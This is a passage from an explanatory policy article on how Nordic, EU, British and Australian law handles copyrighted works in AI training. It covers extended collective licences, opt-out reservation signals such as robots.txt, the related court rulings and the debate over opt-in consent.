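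This matters for the price of a licence, because the library's Borealis models also build on an existing foreign model. In six of the nine skills, the base model that started from Mistral beat the model trained from scratch with all the books and newspapers. Starting from an existing model apparently helped more than adding the nation's copyrighted texts. But Mistral has not disclosed what it trained on, so some of that advantage may have come from copyrighted works for which nobody paid.

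The experiment also doesn't show why the extended collection helped. That collection was twice as large, and since every model trained on the same amount of text, the base models repeated their material more often. A model may benefit from more varied Norwegian text whether or not it is in copyright. This matters little to a government, because most good modern Norwegian prose is in copyright, but it weakens any claim that the experiment measured the value of copyrighted works specifically.

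To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the researchers trained nine copies of the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection, such as newspapers, books, fiction, non-fiction or translated books. Books and newspapers helped overall, but fiction "possibly" made the model worse.

That result doesn't settle how useful novels are as training data, because the tests mostly covered answering questions, correcting grammar, summarising news and translating sentences. Only the measures of variety and readability came close to assessing style, and no test asked for a story. A model that spends its last 10,000 steps on novels may simply get worse at answering questions. There was also no comparison model that spent those steps on more of the base collection, which would have helped to separate the effect of fiction from that of further training. De la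 Rosa and colleagues suggest that their experiments could inform a scheme for paying authors. If lawmakers took the rankings literally, they would pay textbook authors and give novelists nothing, even though a company building a tool for writing fiction might want novels for that purpose.

Book authors have so far received nothing under the new arrangement. Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement on books, but it can't take effect without funding. The government's 2027 budget proposal contained money for the second year of the newspaper agreement but none for books, according to *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister from Kopinor and organisations of publishers and non-fiction authors. The signatories argue that books contribute long, coherent texts and complex reasoning that newspapers lack. Mímir's results support this for books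 in general, but less so for fiction. The dispute illustrates a weakness of the Norwegian model, which is that the licence lasts only as long as politicians want to pay for it. The newspaper agreement runs for at least two years, and either side can end it from the start of 2028.

### Denmark licenses the use of AI tools

Eleven days before the Norwegian signing, Denmark's culture ministry approved the collecting society Tekst & Node for extended licences involving AI. The approval, Kulturministeriet's *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven* (2025), is clearer than Norway's on non-members, but it covers a different activity, the copying of works as input to AI tools. One agreement covers teaching in primary and lower secondary schools and internal administration in educational institutions, and the other covers internal use in workplaces. For instance, a teacher could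 paste a Danish short story into a chatbot and ask for comprehension questions, or an employee could upload a trade article and ask for a summary. Neither agreement allows a company to train a general model for the public.

The approval lasts until 8 December 2029 and covers only works whose rightholders live in Denmark. Tekst & Node had asked for authority to add foreign works once it has agreements with its sister societies abroad. Until then, the teacher can't rely on the licence for a Swedish story. The society must remain representative, and the agreements let any individual forbid the use of their works.

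Kopinor's new agreement with Norway's municipalities, reached after mediation in early 2026, also limits the use of protected material in generative AI. Schools already pay collecting societies for photocopies, so the societies can add AI use to an existing contract that has an established way of dividing the money. An AI company that crawls the web has no such relationship with them.

Many Danish rightholders have reserved their works from the TDM exception in Denmark's copyright act. Foged (2026) reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that the music society Koda and the publishers' association recommended that their members do so, and that the broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus also reserved their rights. A reservation doesn't take works out of Tekst & Node's extended licence, so an owner who wants to prevent both free use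 under the exception and licensed use must opt out of each separately, which Foged calls a "double opt-out".

Suppose that a Danish author writes short stories, belongs to no society, and has published them where schools have lawful access. These are her four possibilities:

| Her choices | What a licensed school may do | What she is owed |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | Mine the stories for free, and put them into AI tools under the licence where the exception doesn't apply | A share of the fee for the licensed use |
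| She makes a reservation only | Put the stories into AI tools under the licence | A share of the fee |
| She makes a withdrawal only | Mine the stories for free, but not use them under the licence | Nothing |
| She makes both | Neither, without her permission | Whatever she negotiates |

In the third row, an author hears about the AI licence, dislikes it and opts out by writing to Tekst & Node. She gives up her share of the money, but the TDM exception still allows her stories to be used for free. To prevent that, she needs to know about the exception, which is the more obscure of the two rules.

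Foged points out that the extended licence gives an author who takes no action some control as well as a share of the fee, because schools and employers must follow its terms. Schools and employers that rely on the exception need not even report what they mined.

The first row also leaves a problem unsolved, because it is not always clear whether putting a story into a chatbot counts as text and data mining. Searching 10,000 stories for vocabulary patterns probably does, but asking for a simplified version of one story for a class of ten-year-olds is much harder to describe that way. Foged assumes that Tekst & Node's agreements cover uses to which the exception does not fully apply, as well as works whose owners have made a reservation. How much a school ought to pay depends on where the line between free and paid use falls.

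### Are the societies selling something that is free?

*Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic collecting societies comply with existing EU law when they license AI uses. In it, Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, does not object to extended licensing as a legal model. But nobody needs permission for a use that a copyright exception clearly covers, so a society that includes such uses in its licences may be charging for something it has no right to sell. Still asks whether this is compatible with the 2014 EU directive on collective management, which requires societies to negotiate in good faith.

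This worry is reasonable. A school's head teacher, for example, doesn't know which Danish authors have reserved their rights or exactly where text and data mining ends, while Tekst & Node knows far more about both. If it charges one price per pupil for all AI use, the school can't tell how much of the fee is for uses that would have been lawful without a licence. Research organisations have an even better case for paying less, since reservations don't bind them when they mine works for scientific research.

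Kopinor takes a much broader view of what needs permission, including training, giving a model documents to consult, and putting works into a prompt. For works without a reservation, at least its position on training is hard to reconcile with the EU exception as Advocate General Szpunar has since interpreted it.

The societies can argue that a licence is needed for works whose owners have made a reservation, because the commercial exception no longer covers those works. Reservations and licences are designed to work together. In 2025 Kopinor drafted new copyright notices for its rightholders that reserve their works from text and data mining and direct users to Kopinor for a licence. According to Still, the scope of the exceptions is uncertain for generative AI, but it is fairly clear that protected content in a model's output needs permission.

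The timing of the Norwegian agreement also helps defend it. When the parties signed it, Norway had not yet written the 2019 directive's exceptions into its copyright act. The government proposed doing so only in March 2026, in Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2026). Norwegian law already allowed some research of this kind, and Mímir relied on that, but the library now wanted to release models that companies could use commercially. The contract it paid for also includes an indemnity and agreed terms for releasing the models, in addition to permission to copy.

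Still's objection is therefore strongest against a flat fee for "all AI use" and weak against a licence for reserved works or for uses outside the exceptions. A collecting society could address much of the objection by stating which uses it charges for and lowering the price where many of the works can be mined without a licence.

### Spain's attempt to license general-purpose AI

Spain proposed extended collective licensing for the activity that Denmark left out, the development of general-purpose AI models. In November 2024 its culture ministry published a draft royal decree under which collecting societies that met certain conditions could have granted developers non-exclusive licences for large numbers of works. The ministry presented this as a way to get creators paid for a use that was already happening without their consent, and to spare them from negotiating with technology companies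 one by one.

Many of those creators, including illustrators, writers, translators and voice actors, opposed the draft. They argued that their work should be available for AI training only if they had explicitly agreed, and that they should not have to discover a licence and then opt out of it. Some also feared that small payments would legitimise systems that compete with them for work, and doubted that the collecting societies could represent professions in which many people had never joined one. The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025 because it lacked support in the sector.

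The doubt about representation was serious. The Nordic societies had spent decades recruiting members before anyone proposed to license AI. A Spanish illustrator who belonged to no society had little reason to think that the approval of a society's members reflected her own wishes. The safeguards in Article 12 might have kept a society without enough members from getting a licence, but they would not have persuaded people who objected to being included by default.

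The offers also differed in funding and purpose. The Norwegian state is paying journalists for a model meant to preserve their language, under a licence that forbids using the model as a substitute for their newspapers. Spanish illustrators were being asked to accept a licence for companies whose image generators might replace them. Because the offers were so different, these cases don't show that Norwegians accept extended licensing and Spaniards don't.

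The customers for collective AI licences in Norway and Denmark have been a national library, schools and workplaces. All operate largely within one country, and the library spends public money. The NOK 45 million is what a government agreed to pay for a cultural project. MBL's lawyer told Greger that it had been hard to find the right price because nobody had done this before. A company that trains a model for the world market, and could do so in another country, would bargain from a very different position. Spain's decree might have shown what such a company would pay and how many authors would withdraw, but the ministry abandoned it before any society could offer a licence.

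## The case for free use unless the rightholder objects

The extended licences in Norway and Denmark serve a national library, schools and workplaces. A company that trains a general-purpose model in the EU relies mainly on Article 4 of the 2019 directive, which lets it copy lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has reserved that right. Supporters argue that this rule gives developers cheap access to most of the web and lets rightholders who object opt out and then sell a licence.

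In his Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Biga argues that an opt-out spares developers the cost of asking every owner, because only those who object need to act and software can read their objections. He also warns that an opt-in rule risks a "tragedy of the anticommons", economists' term for a resource that goes to waste because too many people can veto its use.

He fears that countries with strict rules will lack models that understand their own language and culture. Norway is building such models under a licence negotiated by a publishers' association, but no equivalent body exists for blogs and forum posts.

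Biga estimates that by 2035 the EU's opt-out would preserve €942 billion of additional GDP compared with an opt-in rule, and that an exception without any right to object would deliver €1.2 trillion. He treats the €258 billion difference as the cost of letting owners refuse. He measures both gains against the opt-in rule, so they depend heavily on how much opt-in would slow AI down in Europe, which is hard to know. Biga himself expects strict rules to drive developers to more permissive countries. Europe would then lose investment, but its companies could still buy models trained elsewhere, and much of the economic gain from AI comes from using it. A loss of €942 billion therefore looks too high.

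Biga's other arguments don't depend on the estimate. Developers have spent money on the basis of the current law, and replacing it would take a full legislative cycle and then years of national implementation. Copyright also still applies to what a model produces, so an author who never reserved her rights can object if a chatbot reproduces her story, though not if it writes competing stories in its own words. Biga also thinks that charging for training data now could stifle AI companies before they earn profits that creators might one day share, but that argument weakens as the companies grow.

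Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* adds that the opt-out leaves room for voluntary licences, whereas mandatory licensing would replace deals that are only starting to develop. Some academics are also wary of licensing. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which non-European multinationals would offer AI as a service and questions of creators' consent and the division of revenue would remain unsolved.

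The case for free use assumes that owners can easily refuse and that developers can easily tell when an owner has refused. Biga accepts this condition and asks for standardised, machine-readable reservations with clear criteria for when they are valid. The EU doesn't have these yet.

### How an owner makes a reservation

Most reservations are a few lines in robots.txt. An owner who wants to keep GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, away from a whole site writes:

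```text
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner needs a similar entry for every other AI crawler, and has to add more as companies launch new crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Depending on the country, between 20 and 42 per cent of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name listed only one company's crawlers, and between 18 and 53 per cent blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for anyone to download. A site that blocks OpenAI but not Common Crawl may still end up in OpenAI's training data, because OpenAI can download the site's pages from Common Crawl.

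With other signals, a site specifies a purpose instead of naming crawlers. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed with the EU exception in mind, uses a file on the website, a header that the server sends with a page, or a tag inside the page. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, launched Content Signals in 2025. A site can refuse training by adding `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` to its robots.txt file, and separate settings cover search and the use of a page to answer a question.

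Owners can also put a reservation inside a file. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes a metadata field that states whether anyone may mine an image. It also describes a statement about training, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), that owners can add to the file's record of its origin. A website's terms of service can prohibit mining in ordinary prose. A registry would store reservations in a database, with a digital fingerprint for each work.

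| Signal | What it attaches to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A site, or folders within it | Does not cover copies on other sites |
| Content Signals | A site, or folders within it | Same as robots.txt |
| TDMRep | A site or a page | Does not cover copies on other sites |
| File metadata | One file, wherever it goes | Websites often strip it, and plain text can't carry it |
| Terms of service | Usually a site | A crawler may not find or understand them |
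| Registry | A work, in any recognisable copy | Hard to build for the whole web |

Article 4 lets rightholders reserve their works, but a robots.txt file only covers addresses on one site. Suppose a novelist uses robots.txt to reserve the stories on her own website. If a magazine has published one of them online and a reader has pasted another into a forum, her file has no effect on those copies, and she can't edit the other sites' files. In 2024 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's long-term technical direction, held a workshop with AI companies, publishers and engineers. According to *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), many participants concluded, for this sort of reason, that robots.txt could not be the only solution. On a social network, the company that runs the site decides whether users can express a preference.

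Metadata can stay with a photograph as it is copied from site to site, but many websites delete it to make files smaller or protect privacy. A registry avoids this problem. The music and photography industries already use registries, but participants at the IAB meeting doubted that one could handle the variety of the open web.

Even a perfect signal would give owners only crude control. An owner might accept only non-commercial use, or object to military use. A developer can't apply such conditions after training, because a language model's answers draw on all its training and the developer can't exclude one author's pages from them. The developer would have to leave the work out or build a separate model for each set of conditions. The participants also noted that an opt-out rule favours developers, since works published before their authors had heard of language models usually carry no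 reservation.

### How much of the web this closes off

Developers have lost access to few sites so far. Lawenda found reservations on 0.7 per cent of the German sites and 3.8 per cent of the Czech ones, with the other three countries in between. Website platforms and hosting companies set many of these reservations by default. In every country, more than 93 per cent of the reservations were crawler blocks or Content Signals, and TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.7 per cent.

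The rate is much higher among professional publishers. About half of the roughly 500 that IPTC checked blocked at least one AI crawler. Lawenda also cites an earlier audit of three AI training collections, which found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. So the exception gives developers broad access, but the works they lose are disproportionately ones that somebody paid to have written. At least one AI company at the IAB meeting said there would be "plenty of tokens available" (tokens are the small units of text that models process) even if many owners opted out.

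### What courts accept as machine-readable

European courts have disagreed about which reservations are machine-readable. Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION in Hamburg, had a picture on the website of a stock photo agency, whose terms of use banned automated downloading. LAION copied the picture to compare it with its description. In September 2024 the regional court decided the case under the research exception, but suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary English might be machine-readable if software could understand it.

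In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court took a stricter view. It required a reservation that an automated system could have recognised and acted on when LAION made the copy in 2021, and did not accept that the agency's terms met this standard. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis from a European digital policy group, describes the decision as the first in which a court substantively examined machine-readability in an AI case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then held a hearing in September 2026, so the appeal court's decision may not be final.

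In an Amsterdam case, the form of the reservation was fine but it covered too few bots. The newspaper publisher DPG Media and others sued HowardsHome, whose bot had copied material from their sites. In October 2024 the district court held that the publishers had reserved their rights only against "big AI bots", so the reservation didn't apply to HowardsHome's bot, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. If other courts follow this reasoning, a site that blocks only GPTBot will have reserved its rights only against OpenAI, which would weaken many of the reservations Lawenda counted.

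A Danish court was more favorable to rightholders. In a case between BoligPortal and ReData, it accepted a written policy on a public web page as a valid opt-out, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. The same written opt-out might therefore protect a work in Denmark but not in Germany, and Garrigues points out that this undermines a rule meant to work across the EU market.

This dispute is about who should do the work of communicating an objection. If an objection written in prose is enough, an owner needs no technical skill, but the developer must find and interpret terms on millions of sites in dozens of languages. If only a standard signal counts, the developer's job is simple, but an owner who can't edit a website's code has to rely on someone else. A company that sells software for summarising contracts has a weak argument that its crawler can't interpret "no text and data mining".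 Still, finding the right terms and matching them to the right work is harder than reading one sentence.

Accepting reservations written in prose would make fairly little practical difference, at least on ordinary websites. Lawenda checked samples of terms pages and estimated that reservations found only there would add about 5 per cent to the German total. A decision to accept only TDMRep or something equally specialised would have a far larger effect. Of the 194 publishers in IPTC's data that block GPTBot, 4 per cent also have a TDMRep file.

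### Szpunar's opinion on training

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of these differences in Like Company v Google. In July 2023, one of Like Company's news sites reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and its summary included invented details, such as the dimensions of a pool. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Like Company relies on the separate right EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

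Advocate General Szpunar doesn't regard training as such a use. He called the training questions hypothetical for that reason and for lack of evidence that Google trained on the articles, but he answered them anyway.

Szpunar sets two conditions on his view that the exception generally covers training, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German technology site. The developer must have lawful access, so it can't use obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers such as paywalls. It must also respect rightholders' reservations. Szpunar accepts reservations made through robots.txt, including Google-Extended, a name that websites can list there to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. He would also accept terms of service if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Under that test, the stock agency's terms might have been invalid in 2021 but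 valid today.

Some scholars doubt that the exception can cover generative AI at all, because of the "three-step test" in international and EU copyright law. Under this test, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests. Szpunar concludes that training passes all three steps. This is the most contestable part of his reasoning, because he also accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing income, as Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. However, Szpunar also notes that individual licences involve considerable transaction costs.

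Biga relies on the same transaction costs, which are a reason not to require asking every owner individually. They are a much weaker objection to a collective licence, which exists to avoid them. Szpunar himself says that a tariff may be preferable to bilateral licensing where transaction costs are high. These costs therefore support an opt-out over an opt-in, but they don't show that the use should be free.

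For checking whether a developer respected a reservation, Szpunar refers owners to the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires. That summary doesn't list individual works, so it would not have helped Like Company prove that Google had trained on its articles.

The judges are deliberating and have not yet ruled. Szpunar recommends that they declare both training questions inadmissible, so a judgment that follows him could leave national courts without a binding answer on training or on reservations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, his main advice concerns the chatbot's answers. He thinks a chatbot that fetches an article may repeat its facts, but can infringe the publisher's right if it circumvents a barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

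### Whether refusing gives owners something to sell

Supporters of the exception say that reserving rights puts an owner in a position to bargain. Szpunar makes a similar claim about chatbots that look up the news. He sees publishers as having a "strong bargaining position" because they can block the chatbots, which need news to answer questions accurately.

Schrepel, who writes about competition law, doubts this. Google uses the same bots to collect pages for search and for the chatbot, as Szpunar himself records, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring it readers. If one publisher refuses, the chatbot can use another's report of the same event. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and notes that Szpunar cites none of the competition authorities that have studied bargaining between publishers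 and Google.

His objection is weaker for training, which a publisher can refuse without giving up search traffic. A publisher can list Google-Extended in robots.txt without blocking Google's search crawler, and Microsoft has said that its new training settings will not affect a site's place in Bing. The objection is stronger for Google's AI summaries in search results. According to IPTC, a publisher can keep its text out of them with the `nosnippet` tag, but the tag was originally made to control the extracts shown under ordinary search results.

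The other half of Schrepel's objection also applies to training, because a developer can usually do without any one owner's work. A newspaper group with millions of articles may still have enough to interest a developer. But a developer is unlikely to ask the novelist for a licence to her stories, so she earns nothing by reserving them unless a collecting society can sell a licence for her.

### The search for a common standard

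Participants at the 2024 IAB meeting agreed that the current confusion helped nobody. Publishers had to study each AI company's instructions and keep watching for changes. One participant said, "Robots.txt is broken and we broke it". The participants suggested that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, define a shared vocabulary, ways of attaching it to websites, and a rule for combining conflicting signals. They left registries, enforcement and audits out of the initial work.

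Progress has been slow. An IETF working group planned to submit the vocabulary for approval in August 2026, according to the page for Keller and Thomson's December 2025 draft, but in September it published another version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). A companion draft by engineers at Google and Mozilla, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), would let sites express these preferences in robots.txt or in the headers sent with each page.

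The big AI companies have meanwhile backed a simpler scheme. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a single robots.txt entry against training, and Anthropic, one of whose employees wrote the proposal, submitted it to the IETF the same day. KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) describes the syntax. To refuse training on everything except a press section, a site would write:

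```text
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

This would spare owners from keeping a list of crawlers up to date. But the entry doesn't stop a crawler from fetching pages, and it doesn't affect data that a company has already collected. Microsoft plans to start honouring it on 1 February 2027 and Google at some point that year, while OpenAI has promised only "the coming months" and Anthropic has given no date. The companies also interpret it differently. The proposal covers only generative training, but at Google the entry will also stop Gemini from looking up a site's pages to answer questions (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

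Under the proposal, a general instruction telling all crawlers to stay away doesn't count as an objection to training. That may make sense to an engineer, since the instruction covers fetching pages, not using them. But an owner who has shut out every crawler will reasonably think that this includes AI companies, and may not learn that a developer who gets the pages from another source sees no objection. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that the scheme is also voluntary, though in the EU a court could treat the entry as a legally valid reservation regardless of what the companies have promised.

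The European Commission is trying to draw up its own list of accepted opt-out signals. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already promise to follow robots.txt and other protocols that standards bodies adopt or that the parties generally agree on at EU level. In early 2026 the Commission asked for views on which protocols should qualify. It was considering seven candidates, but participants at a June workshop disagreed so widely that it postponed the next workshop.

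The technology industry opposes all seven. Writing for a policy site of the trade body Computer & Communications Industry Association, de Champris (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission should leave the choice to bodies like the IETF. He objects that TDMRep duplicates robots.txt and is not an official web standard. He also argues that metadata inside files is easy to change or remove and can't reliably show who owns a work, and complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops.

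The technical criticism of metadata is sound, and participants at the IAB meeting raised much of it. But if the Commission accepted only signals that attach to websites, it would leave out photographers and writers whose work appears mainly on other people's sites. Developers could honour metadata where it survives and not treat its absence as permission. An EU registry could help with copies that have lost their metadata, although someone would have to check that the people registering works own them. Until there is an agreed list of signals, owners who want to be safe have to use several at once, and IPTC recommends thirteen techniques.

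### The proposals in Britain and Australia

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting companies train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out, an exception like the EU's. Creators overwhelmingly opposed the proposal and the government dropped it, as the Creators' Rights Alliance (2026), a coalition of British creators' organisations, recounts in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*.

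All 23 members of the alliance signed that letter in October 2026 because Australia was considering a similar opt-out for commercial developers. The Australian government had ruled out a text and data mining exception a year earlier. The alliance wants developers to get permission first. It points out that one dataset, LAION-5B, refers to almost 6 billion images, and that no creator could opt out every copy of every work, including copies on social media.

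British organisations care about Australian law because copyright depends on where the copying happens. If Australia allowed training by default, a company could copy British novels there without permission, even though Britain had rejected the same rule. Biga argues that Europe should not tighten its law because developers can move their copying elsewhere, and the alliance gives the same reason for Australia not to loosen its law. Biga also argues for continuity, which in the EU means keeping an exception that developers already rely on. Britain and Australia have no such exception for commercial training, so continuity there favours copyright owners, who have built their businesses on the right to be asked.

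## The case for asking permission first

A musician who wants to re-record part of somebody else's song in a new one has to get a licence first. Rasin (2025), a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, uses this practice, called interpolation, to show how odd an opt-out would look outside AI. Under an opt-out, songwriters would have to search for every new song that borrowed from theirs or accept the unauthorised use. Creators' groups argue that AI companies want to be excused from a rule that other users of music, pictures and text have to follow.

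The analogy is imperfect because people hear an interpolation, while nobody listens to the copy that a developer makes for training. Copyright law also allows some copying without permission, so calling copyright a right to be asked doesn't settle whether training should be one of the exceptions. Supporters of opt-in therefore rely heavily on practical arguments. In its letter to the Australian government, the Creators' Rights Alliance refers to a list of these arguments by Ed Newton-Rex, a choral composer who used to work at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights.

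### The work of refusing

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), Newton-Rex uses himself as an example. He has put recordings on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify and his own website, sold sheet music through two publishers, and written for newspapers and journals. He got the copyright in these works automatically, but to keep them out of AI training he would have to find every copy and reserve his rights in it, and do the same for everything he publishes in future.

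He can't control every copy of his work. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and sometimes broadcast the recording, all without needing to contact him first (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). A registry of digital fingerprints wouldn't reliably catch these recordings, because software that recognises one recording can miss the same composition in another. He also points to Meta's smart glasses, because Meta has confirmed that it may train on what they capture. A painting seen through the glasses has no web address or metadata to carry a reservation of rights.

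An opt-in rule makes the developer responsible for identifying such copies, though it doesn't make them any easier to identify. A developer that found a choir's recording would have to work out who wrote the music, and leave the recording out if it couldn't find the composer.

Newton-Rex also argues that most people miss their chance to opt out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 per cent said AI developers must ask for permission. He attributes the gap mainly to people not knowing they could opt out, and partly to hesitation among those who did know.

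That probably explains some of it, but the two figures measure different things, because someone can insist on being asked and then say yes. The British artists' society DACS surveyed 1,000 artists, and 84 per cent said they would license their work for AI if paid. The AudioSparx deal also seems to be one Newton-Rex described to the Lords, in which Stability AI licensed 800,000 songs for a share of its revenue. If so, the members who stayed in could expect some money, unlike a website owner who doesn't reserve their rights under the EU exception. In that case, the 10 per cent is a better guide to how many people might withdraw from an extended collective licence than to how many object to free training.

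There is stronger evidence that small owners are less likely to refuse. In July 2024 Cloudflare found that four of the ten most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, compared with 3 per cent of the top million. AI crawlers visited the smaller sites about half as often, but that is not enough to explain the difference in blocking.

### Refusing too late

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so an author who opted out that September would have been too late to keep their work out of a model that was still in use in November 2024. Once a developer releases a model for download, nobody can recall it. Developers also train new models on text written by older ones, so a work can still influence models that were never trained on it directly.

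*Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work*, by the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners, adds that developers can't remove a work from a trained model. That is also true when an owner agrees and later regrets it, but delay does more harm under opt-out. When an author is slow to give permission under opt-in, the developer goes without one work among millions until its next training run, whereas an author who is slow to opt out loses control of her work for as long as anyone uses the model. This is the best argument for opt-in, and better opt-out signals would not weaken it much.

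Other objections on Newton-Rex's list have weakened since 2024. He complained then that publishers who refused training would also disappear from search engines, but they can now refuse Google's training without leaving its search results. He also complained that owners couldn't keep up with new crawlers. The single robots.txt entry that the large AI companies backed in October 2026 should help owners who want to refuse everyone, but an owner who wants to allow only one developer will still have to watch for new crawlers.

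### Denmark's deadline for the opt-out

A Danish government panel, the Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, found that the current opt-out system "does not function effectively in practice". It recommended EU-wide rules on how owners make a reservation and how developers must process and document it. The group said owners should be able to make one general reservation without significant cost and check that developers comply, and developers who ignore it should face effective sanctions. If such measures haven't solved the practical problems by the end of 2026, the group wants Article 4 changed to require explicit consent for text and data mining. The Danish Media Association, a member of the group, wanted that change immediately.

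The EU is almost certain to miss this deadline. In *Key Issues* (2026), written in October for the European Commission's copyright consultation, Creative Commons complains that developers still have no agreed standard and don't respect existing tools. The Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* closed only in November, and its title still describes the initiative as "potential". But Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of works, reaches a different conclusion than the Danes do. It wants a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, and does not ask for opt-in.

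The Danish group also recommended a specific provision in Danish law for extended collective licences covering AI. The country's Copyright Licence Tribunal would be able to settle disputes over their terms and price. At EU level, the group wanted lawmakers to consider multinational licences and a way for countries to recognise each other's arrangements for non-members, which would go some way towards solving the problem that extended licences stop at the border. It noted, too, that nothing currently obliges a developer to negotiate an extended licence or to take part in mediation. It therefore suggested trying final-offer arbitration for the press, in which each side names its terms and an independent body picks the more reasonable offer. (It also made proposals on disclosing training data.)

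These two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because an extended licence would still let developers use works whose owners had never agreed. The group evidently thinks that payment, a representative society and a right to withdraw make up for the lack of consent. Many supporters of opt-in disagree, as Spain's culture ministry discovered.

### Asking again each time someone uses the model

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to train is too crude by itself. A singer who agrees to training has no say in what users later make with the model, or for how long. They propose a further check each time a user makes a request. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company also owns a major record label.

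An AI agent reads the user's request and identifies any specific works or people in it. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, a database in which rightholders state what they allow. They can limit permission to certain works, kinds of change, purposes or periods, and can revoke it later. The model generates the output only if the request meets all the conditions, and the system logs the result so that the rightholders can be credited and paid. If a work isn't in the registry, the system refuses the request.

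The paper gives an example based on the singer Grimes, who lets people use her voice with their own songs. If a user asks for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the system refuses because the song isn't in the registry and Grimes's permission doesn't cover other people's copyrighted songs. It then helps the user change the request. If the user had uploaded an original song, the system would have agreed.

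This would give artists some control over their voice and style, which copyright largely leaves unprotected. It would also let them change their minds, at least about future requests. But the check only works when a user refers to a specific person. A request for "a sad piano ballad" wouldn't trigger it, even though the model may have learned to write ballads from thousands of songs. Hutiri and colleagues accept that nobody can obtain consent from an entire genre, and that famous artists may gain far more than obscure ones. It is also unclear who would run the registry, how accurately the agents could check requests, and how easily users could trick them. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer could presumably leave the check out. The novelist whose stories went into the training data would gain very little, because few users would ask for her by name, so she would still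 need a say over the training itself.

### Collective licences that cover only people who agree

Developers could buy an ordinary collective licence, which covers only people who have agreed to it, instead of asking every owner separately. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has been preparing one for text. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center announced another in *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing*. Sweden's STIM launched a music licence in 2025 (CISAC, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*), and its German counterpart GEMA began selling a licensed dataset in 2026.

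| Licence | What it covers | Who takes part | Developers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA | Text, for training, fine-tuning and looking up sources | Publishers and authors who opt in | None (early talks in March 2026) |
| Copyright Clearance Center | Training models for use outside the developer's own organisation | Rightholders who choose to join | None |
| STIM | Music, with payment for training and for the use of outputs | Members, song by song | Songfox, which makes covers and AI-generated songs |
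| GEMA | About 178,000 sound files, for tools whose output doesn't compete with the music | Five music companies at launch, open to others | Klangio, which turns recordings into sheet music |

STIM combines collective management with individual consent in an unusual way. According to STIM (2026), its members voted to let the society manage their AI rights from 1 June unless they opt out. But STIM can license a song for AI only after the songwriter has approved that song. If a songwriter does nothing, STIM manages her AI rights but cannot license her songs for AI.

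So much control keeps the catalogue small. STIM represents more than 100,000 songwriters and publishers but deliberately started with a limited selection of music. Its licence relies on software from the Swedish company Sureel, which is supposed to trace each output back to the songs that influenced it so that STIM can divide the money. Hutiri and colleagues describe this kind of attribution as technically difficult.

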